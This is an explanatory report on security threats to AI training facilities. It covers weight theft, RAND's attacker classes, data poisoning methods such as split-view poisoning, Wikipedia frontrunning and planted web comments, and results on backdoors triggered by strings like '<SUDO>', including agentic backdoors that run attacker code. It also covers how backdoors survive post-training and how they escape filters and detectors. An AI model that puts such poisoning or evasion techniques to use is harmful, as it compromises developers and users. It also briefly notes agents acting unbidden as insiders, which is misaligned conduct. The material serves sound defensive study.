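# Security threats specific to AI training pipelines and data centres

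## What an AI training facility contains and who attacks it

An AI training facility is a data centre used mainly to turn very large amounts of text, images and other data into a working AI model. Thousands of accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs) work for weeks or months on a single computation, the training run. The run produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. By the estimate RAND used, producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

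An attacker can steal from an AI training facility, alter something in it, or stop its work. Security engineers classify these as attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. Which of the three matters most depends on the stage of the model's life cycle.

### From raw data to a deployed model

Developers scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators, so, as RAND notes, they have less exclusive control over it. Software then cleans the material and cuts it into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. An attacker who gains access at this stage can copy the dataset, which costs a lot to assemble and may contain personal records. A more distinctive attack is data poisoning, which means planting or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. It can begin on a public web page before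 the developer has collected anything. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), a threat catalogue from the networking company, also lists tampering with the labels that annotators attach to examples, and with snapshots and shards, the frozen copies and slices of a stored dataset. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, adds that where a model trains on a live stream, as fraud-detection models do, an attacker can stop the work at this stage by keeping the data from arriving in time.

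Pretraining is the longest stage of training. The training program feeds the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the error. The program adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this over the whole dataset. Anyone who can change the code that does this, whether the developer's own scripts or a library such as PyTorch, can change what the model learns or copy the weights during training. Stopping the run may be easier. The machines work in step, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed node (a single server) can set off a cascade that halts weeks of training.

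Training runs also fail without being attacked. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of large training jobs, notes that Meta's run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which hold the weights, the optimiser state (the running statistics that set the size of each adjustment) and the seeds of the random number generators, so that the run can resume after a failure.

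*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents a smaller and more recent run, the training of a model named Solar Open on 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators between August and December 2025. The engineers counted 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or nine to ten a day. Each save travelled from accelerator memory across the network to a file server. Five organisations ran the environment together. Many partly trained copies of a model can therefore exist long before its release, on storage that staff of several companies may have reason to access.

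The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of existing standards, describes checkpoints as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. Stealing one from late in training is close to stealing the finished model. If an attacker alters a checkpoint, the next restart loads the alteration. If they delete the recent ones, the developer loses all the work since the last good copy.

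A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and strengthens whatever scored well. Many also quantise the weights, storing each number in fewer bits so that the model runs more cheaply. Most of these steps are short next to pretraining. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) itemises the computation behind one release:

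| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, broad phase | about 25,147 |
| Continued pretraining, final "annealing" phase | about 4,988 |
| Training on long documents | 4,977 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 17,205 |
| Reinforcement learning, production run | 763 |
| Quantisation and calibration | 8 |

The figures leave out failed and experimental runs, and the proportions at a frontier laboratory may be quite different. A conversion that took only eight GPU-hours still produced a new version of the weights, so the compute a step uses is a poor indicator of the protection it needs. Post-training also adds example answers, scoring programs and adapters, all of which an attacker could alter. Adapters are small add-on sets of weights that change a model's behaviour without retraining it.

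At deployment, the developer loads the weights onto servers that answer requests from the public. Commercial use requires those servers to stay online, which, as RAND points out, limits how far anyone can isolate them. An attacker can try to copy the model without access to the weights by sending it many queries and training a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Attackers can also slow the service or bring it down by flooding it with requests designed to use a lot of computation. Guo and Tomlinson also worry that staff could accidentally put an incorrect or unapproved model into production, and they want a person to approve each model before it goes into production.

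### The cluster and the building

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones for computing, data storage, access and management. NIST first drew up this scheme for scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone holds the accelerators. Each has high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, because ordinary server memory cannot supply data fast enough. During training, this memory holds the weights, the gradients and the current batch of data. A link such as Nvidia's NVLink connects the accelerators within a rack, and a network such as InfiniBand connects the racks. These connections form the cluster fabric, which lets tens of thousands of chips act as one machine.

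What travels over the fabric is mostly gradients. In the simplest arrangement every accelerator holds a full copy of the weights *w* and works on its own slice of the data. With *N* accelerators, number *i* computes a gradient *g*ᵢ, and the cluster then averages them all in an operation that engineers call all-reduce:

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

Every accelerator then makes the same update, *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small step size, and the next round begins. For a large model, engineers also split the weights across chips, which adds traffic. Averaging the gradients has two consequences for security. No accelerator can start the next round until the average arrives, so one stalled machine holds up the rest. A wrong gradient from one chip also reaches every copy of the model through the average, although its contribution is divided by *N*.

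These exchanges are east-west traffic, meaning data that moves between machines inside the facility, and they come in short, intense bursts. To keep up, clusters use remote direct memory access, which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without the operating system handling each transfer.

The storage zone has several layers, and the faster ones cost more. Raw data usually goes into object storage, which has no folders and offers two basic operations, storing an object and retrieving it. Faster file systems supply data to the accelerators and store the checkpoints.

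The access zone connects the facility to the outside world. Researchers and administrators log in through it, and data transfer nodes carry datasets in and results out. If the facility also serves a finished model, a gateway in this zone receives the public's requests. All data entering or leaving the building, called north-south traffic, passes through this zone, and some high-security sites limit its rate.

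Administrators work from the management zone, where software schedules jobs, assigns identities, records events and configures the other machines. This software reaches each server through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on the motherboard that runs independently of the server's operating system. An administrator can use a BMC to cut a server's power, change how it boots, or install new firmware, the low-level code built into the hardware. An intruder who takes over the management zone can do the same, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that such a compromise can spread across the cluster.

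The four zones do not cover the building. The NIST draft excludes power distribution, cooling and the control systems that run them (operational technology, or OT), as well as the site perimeter, personnel and supply chain. Guo and Tomlinson leave these to a companion effort, but they note that an attack on power or cooling can deny service just as an attack on the computers can.

### What conventional IT security takes for granted

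Conventional defences use a firewall or login service at the perimeter to control access to the valuable systems inside. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between machines already inside the perimeter, so it does not pass through those controls. Conventional defenders also expect to inspect traffic by placing a device in its path. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, accelerator fabrics have no such inspection points, and monitoring tools from ordinary offices may not cope with the volume.

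An ordinary IT department assumes that an update fixes a known vulnerability and that a clean reinstallation removes an intruder, but malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation and even a change of disks. It also expects to restore damaged data from a backup, but a checkpoint saved after tampering preserves the tampering.

Other organisations face many of the same threats. Banks and ministries are also exposed to firmware implants, and their perimeter defences also fail. Guo and Tomlinson call firewalls and virtual private networks often inadequate against insiders, compromised credentials and supply chain attacks, but these threaten any large organisation. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used standards were not written with AI training in mind, yet it calls many of their controls directly applicable and even foundational. Its analysis covers only facilities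 with a single owner and tenant that train frontier models, so it provides little information about rented clouds.

Incident response may have a larger gap. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST reported that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST based this judgement on consultation, without testing the procedures.

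### Five classes of attacker

How much each of these weaknesses matters depends on who is trying to exploit it. RAND sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), uses the same definitions.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical actors |
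|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
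| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's OC3 category includes both criminal gangs, which have tools but no access, and resentful researchers, who have access but may lack tools. RAND groups them together because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the specific measures only partly overlap.

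OC4 and OC5 attacks are more likely than their budgets suggest. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a state that already has the tools can launch another attack for far less than the full development cost. The evidence on these two levels is also thinner. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Several said that the public never hears of most highly resourced state attacks.

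RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. In 2024, it judged that it was not yet feasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the top class, the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

The scale of salaries, months and budgets does not cover autonomous AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count among a facility's "insiders". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in October 2026 three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary practices for incidents in which the AI system is the source of the problem and there may be no outside attacker. The practices cover significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed.

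### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

After defining the attackers, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, in nine categories, that they might use to steal a model's weights. Each vector brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a real operation would usually use several in sequence.

| Category | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software that lacks an available patch; zero-days, flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed |
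| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, password cracking |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in its encryption, deliberate backdoors |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Misconfiguration, less secure copies of the data |
| AI-specific | 5 | Distillation, compromise of the machine-learning supply chain |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment |
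| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Purchased equipment, outside code in the codebase |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

Only five of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list are specific to AI, and three of those are close to older attacks. Finding flaws in machine-learning software and deliberately compromising its suppliers would be ordinary attacks if the target were a payroll system. Prompt-triggered code execution, in which text sent to a model causes the surrounding system to run an attacker's code, resembles many earlier attacks through hostile input. The other two are extraction, which recovers a model's internals from its answers, and distillation, which trains an imitation on those answers. RAND expects most security experts to recognise a majority of the list. The techniques that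 even senior experts do not know, or dismiss as infeasible, come mostly from well-resourced states and need not involve AI.

The count is rough, though. RAND included a route if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for secret use, or if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely. Several of the AI-specific routes met the last criterion. The experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was highly uncertain, so their number in 2024 reflects what experts expected as much as what attackers had done. Distillation, at least, is in use. Guo and Tomlinson point to cases that Anthropic has flagged. The 2026 sequel by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers the theft of research techniques and know-how. It lists 44 routes in the same nine categories, and again five count as AI-specific. The experts who took part worried most about people, especially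 employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation.

A bigger limitation is that RAND studied only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It left out data poisoning because poisoning is less likely to be part of a theft, and it left the integrity and availability of models to other researchers, though it considered them important. The sequel covers poisoning, but only as a means of theft, in which an attacker plants data so that a deployed model leaks secrets when triggered. Conventional security is also likely to work best against theft, because weights are a file, though a very large one, and organisations have decades of practice at preventing file theft.

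That experience applies less easily to alteration. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) divides the AI threat landscape into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. The last three exist in any large computing facility, but the first two raise a problem that is unusual in file security. A poisoned document can look like any other, and a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, sits among billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. Defenders may have no reliable way to find such changes afterwards, so how much of AI security is new depends a good deal on whether access controls, signed files and careful logs can keep them out.

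## Poisoned training data

Most attacks on a data centre start with gaining access to it. Data poisoning can skip that step, because the attacker can publish text where the developer's crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) will collect it with the other training data. This breaks no access rule, so it causes no failed logins and sets off no alarms.

An attacker might poison training data to make a model favour one company, repeat a false claim to all its users, or perform worse at everything. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger can be as simple as an odd string of characters, and a developer who tests the model without it sees nothing wrong.

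### How planted text becomes a backdoor

Suppose a few hundred documents in a pretraining dataset each contain some ordinary prose, then a peculiar string, then nonsense. The string appears nowhere else in the dataset, so nonsense always follows it. Each time the model trains on one of these documents, the gradient update adjusts its weights to make nonsense slightly more likely after the string. With enough repetitions, the model learns this link the same way it learns which words tend to follow "once upon a".

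It may seem odd that so few documents could matter. If poisoned text makes up a share *ε* of the data, the training program is minimising

*L*(*w*) = (1 − *ε*) *L*_clean(*w*) + *ε* *L*_poison(*w*)

where each *L* is the average prediction error on that kind of text. With *ε* at a millionth, the second term looks negligible. But clean text never contains the trigger, so the first term hardly depends on what the model does after it, and almost nothing in the clean data pushes back. That argument is informal, but it does suggest why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share.

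Making a model worse in general is a different problem, because there the clean data does push back. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether someone had corrupted part of the data. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by the text in front of it, so lower is better. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

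Δ(*ε*) = *P*_poisoned / *P*_clean − 1 ≈ *C* *ε*ᵃ

If the error changed smoothly around the best clean weights, *a* would equal 2, and halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and his colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry a lot of the information. Whatever the exponent, the damage shrinks with the poisoned share, so someone with a few hundred documents in a huge corpus has little hope of making the model noticeably worse overall. Halder's team used larger poisoned shares than backdoor researchers do and did not test any backdoors.

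### Getting text into the dataset

For years, most papers on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training dataset and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) identified two ways an attacker could alter one.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes an attack called split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures later, sometimes years later. By then some website owners have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys those names can put different pictures at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets with hundreds of millions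 of images each. The researchers bought a few lapsed names for each of ten datasets, served no pictures, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested privately whether poisoning such a small share of the data would have any effect. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. The model then gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time.

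Their second method, frontrunning, was to make a malicious edit to a Wikipedia article shortly before software copied the article into one of the periodic snapshots used to train AI models. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but the edit would stay in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. In 2022 the snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time the edits. From past edit records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they conceded that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

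Wikipedia is a small part of what models now read, though. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. They looked instead at comment sections, which let strangers add text to an enormous number of ordinary pages, and estimated how much of that text would survive on its way into a training set:

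| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The crawled page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts plain text from the page | 71.9% |
| The page then passes the rule-based, language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | about 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages, most of which would have no comment section. A program could handle that many. The estimate is uncertain because Graf and her colleagues simulated the comments on stored copies of pages, and real sites may block automated posting in ways that a stored copy doesn't reveal. They also used only one set of filters, and a commercial laboratory's may be stricter. The same calculation ruled out online advertising as a route, because the text of an advert doesn't end up in the extracted page.

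There is little evidence that anyone has maliciously poisoned training data. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for web addresses where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and the only match belonged to a speculator showing adverts. Propaganda is a more likely example of deliberate poisoning. heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* describes the Russian "Pravda" network as a deliberate attempt to get propaganda into AI training data, but it is much harder to establish that the network affected any particular model than that it tried to.

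### The 250-document result

Until late 2025, researchers usually described pretraining attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker controlled, often 0.1%. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, models trained on more data are harder to poison because the attacker must supply more documents. At 0.1%, poisoning a corpus of a billion documents would take a million documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller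 sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, which was `<SUDO>` according to Anthropic's account. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. They considered the text visibly broken if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

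The table shows how much the two ways of counting differ. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column shows how many documents of that length an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the training text.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
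| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the billion-document corpus, an attacker would need 250 poisoned documents instead of a million, or 4,000 times fewer. If the count does stay constant, collecting more data makes the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to plant the same amount of text.

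Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution and explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant while the clean data grows twentyfold. In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates that include poison, and a crowded batch puts many examples into a single update.

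### How far the result extends

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor can be, and it is mostly a nuisance. The team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while leading developers train on trillions. They also stopped before the post-training that would turn these models into assistants. Anthropic therefore limits its claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which comes from outside Anthropic, likewise argues that the finding makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

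Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The largest agent ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was one that would occur naturally in the victim's own requests. The figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into the agent's input. A prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked, which is lenient but fair for an agent that many people use all day.

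Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the rare-string version. At 0.1% of the data, the run they used for comparison succeeded on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% it succeeded on 0.8%, and at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, on 1.4%. The researchers attribute the rise between the last two to noise, since they could afford only one run at each level. The 2,500 documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A similar volume of text therefore produced a strong backdoor for a trivial behaviour and a barely detectable one for a dangerous behaviour. The models, triggers and success measures differ too much for a clean comparison, and Hu and colleagues didn't test the constant-count claim itself, because they never held the count fixed while enlarging the corpus. Still, 250 documents is a poor rule of thumb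 for anything harder than gibberish.

### Poison in the later stages of training

Post-training datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, and developers usually assemble them privately. An attacker must therefore gain access, perhaps by taking a job with a contractor that writes example answers or by breaking into the contractor's systems. With that access, the attacker can add examples that directly demonstrate the unwanted behaviour.

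The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor also seems to stay roughly constant in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether the backdoor worked. They saw the same in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

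*SilentCall* (2026) is the closest to an independent replication. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden call to outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the developer could not detect the backdoor from the training error. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the study is a much weaker test of dilution than the earlier work, which covered a hundredfold range. It still shows that the required number of poisoned examples can be several times higher than 250. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger too, so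 the backdoor was no longer hidden.

Extra clean data may even help the attacker under some conditions. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments with artificial number sequences, in which diluting the poison could strengthen a backdoor that made the model answer in German. That would fit the earlier finding about crowded batches. But the effect is fragile. Adding ordinary instructions and answers to the mix weakened the backdoor, and in a second model the backdoor did not consistently strengthen when the clean examples were random integers. The results are a reason to distrust dilution as a defence, but they probably don't support a broader conclusion.

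Attackers can also poison preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they would prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's answers. If an attacker labels harmful answers as better whenever a trigger is present, the reward model learns to score them highly in those cases, and further training then steers the main model towards them. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration of this by Rando and Tramèr. They also cite an attack by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to give chosen words and phrases a negative slant. Few of these earlier studies varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately, so most don't show how the attacks would scale.

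### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Clean training after pretraining sometimes removes the effects of poisoned data, at least partly. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They describe the earlier evidence on safety training as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors survived more often in larger models, but they had planted them after pretraining.

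Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. For the naturally occurring trigger in the largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. Surprisingly, the backdoor hardly showed before fine-tuning. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and the planted behaviour appeared once clean fine-tuning taught it that format. A developer who tested for backdoors only at the end of pretraining would have missed it. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other on the pretraining benchmarks.

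Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend with size. Their poison had no trigger but praised one company over a rival, and they measured how often the model preferred the praised company. After pretraining with 0.1% poison, that preference rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning then removed more of the shift in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest and less than 15% in the largest.

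These results may be compatible. Fine-tuning examples never include a backdoor's trigger, so they never correct the backdoor, whereas a general preference could affect any conversation, so fine-tuning could overwrite it. The two studies also tested ranges of model size that barely overlap. Neither team has tested a model near the size of a commercial one, so it's unclear which trend would matter more at that scale.

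Reinforcement learning looks like the least dependable way to remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning software-engineering agents on clean data substantially reduced the backdoor's success rate, but subsequent reinforcement learning could preserve the remaining backdoor behaviour and in some settings increased the success rate again. Longer or different training might have removed the backdoor. The safest remedy is to retrain from scratch without the poisoned documents, which requires identifying them.

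### Screening the data

Developers already filter web text heavily to remove bad writing, spam and text in the wrong language, but an attacker's carefully written text can pass these filters. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant.

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model, an attacker who expects a filter to catch 99% of them can plant 25,000. Developers could make the filter stricter, because wrongly discarding 0.1% of a billion documents would barely affect the model. But that would leave a million rejected documents, and nobody is going to read through them to find out whether there had been an attack.

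Current poison filters are also erratic. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for multimodal data (images with text) that automatically estimates how much to remove. Against one kind of backdoor, the filter caught every poisoned example when they made up 10% of the data, but only 3.38% of them when they made up 20%, leaving a backdoor that still worked about 90% of the time. Even 10% is tens of thousands of times larger than the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter gibberish experiment, so success at that level is weak evidence that the filter would stop web-scale poisoning.

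Some developers use software to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish and repeated instructions, which would presumably defeat the simplest 250-document attack. But about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived the rewriting, because a rewriting program is supposed to preserve what a text claims.

Provenance records document where each item came from, when, and whether it has changed since. They work almost perfectly against split-view poisoning. The dataset's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of every image (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and the downloader rejects anything that doesn't match. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted such hashes after their warning. However, this check also discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one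 older set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because website owners had resized or re-encoded them.

Delaying the release of snapshots protects against frontrunning. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, the share of vandalism caught would rise from 50% to 90%. The delay would be less effective against a patient attacker whose edits look reasonable to an editor.

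Neither method helps much with the open web, where there is no trusted original to compare against. A hash proves that a comment hasn't changed since the crawler saw it, but the comment may have been poisoned from the start. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flagging text that appears between one crawl and the next. These measures seem sensible and fairly inexpensive to implement, but the researchers did not test how much poison they would stop. Good records also let a developer who discovers one poisoned source find everything else that came from it.

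### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

If screening fails, the remaining option is to examine the model. The largest public effort to do so was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme concluded with *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). It excluded data screening and concentrated on finished models, on the grounds that many organisations get their models from someone else and never see the training data.

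Its teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the examiner has a set of similar models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion starts from a suspected misbehaviour and searches for an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the more successful approach, particularly as the models got bigger, but it takes far more computation.

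Triggers are much harder to find in language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different five-token strings, and a trigger could also be a topic or the course of a conversation, and then there is no fixed string to find. The report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Methods also transferred poorly between fields, so a good detector for image models needed a lot of rework before it could handle text.

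Detectors can also raise false alarms. Models learn accidental shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these as if someone had planted them. A detector that finds one has found a real weakness but not necessarily an attack. Even when a detector found a planted backdoor, the TrojAI teams had no reliable way to remove it without damaging the model or leaving part of the backdoor behind.

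A developer who trains its own model is somewhat better placed to detect poisoning than the organisations TrojAI was meant for, because it can inspect the data and compare checkpoints from different points in the run, but relying on detection alone would be rash. Hu and colleagues put more faith in limiting what a deployed agent can do, by running it in an isolated environment with few permissions and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These are ordinary security measures, and they work the same way whether a bad command came from a backdoor or a mistake. They offer no protection against a model that has learned to favour one company's products, because it does nothing that a permission system would block.

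## Compromised software, model files and data contractors

Besides text from the web, AI developers use open-source software, models that others have published, and training examples from contractors. An attacker who compromises one of these suppliers can reach the developer through a channel the developer already trusts. Security engineers call this a supply chain attack. Such attacks are a familiar problem with software packages, but model files and contractor-written training data add new difficulties.

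### Malicious packages

A training script usually relies on a library such as PyTorch, which relies on other packages, which rely on still others. Together they form the script's dependency tree. Python's standard installer, pip, fetches them automatically, mostly from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public catalogue that accepts uploads from anyone. Whoever controls one package in the tree can run code on every machine that installs that package.

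In December 2022 an attacker exploited the search rules of pip, Python's package installer, to send malicious code to PyTorch users. PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which the project kept in its own catalogue. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python catalogue. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* explains that pip gave PyPI priority when it searched both catalogues, so it installed the attacker's version. That version copied usernames, network addresses, files from the user's home directory, and environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. This method, called dependency confusion, would work equally well against software unrelated to AI, such as accounting software.

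An attacker can also take over a genuine package. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program switch between AI providers through a single interface. It often has access to the user's keys for all of those providers, which makes it attractive to thieves.

On 19 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by the security company Aqua. Five days later the group used similar methods to compromise LiteLLM, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over the next few days. It didn't cancel all the old ones at once, and Aqua thinks the attacker may have used one that still worked to steal the replacements.

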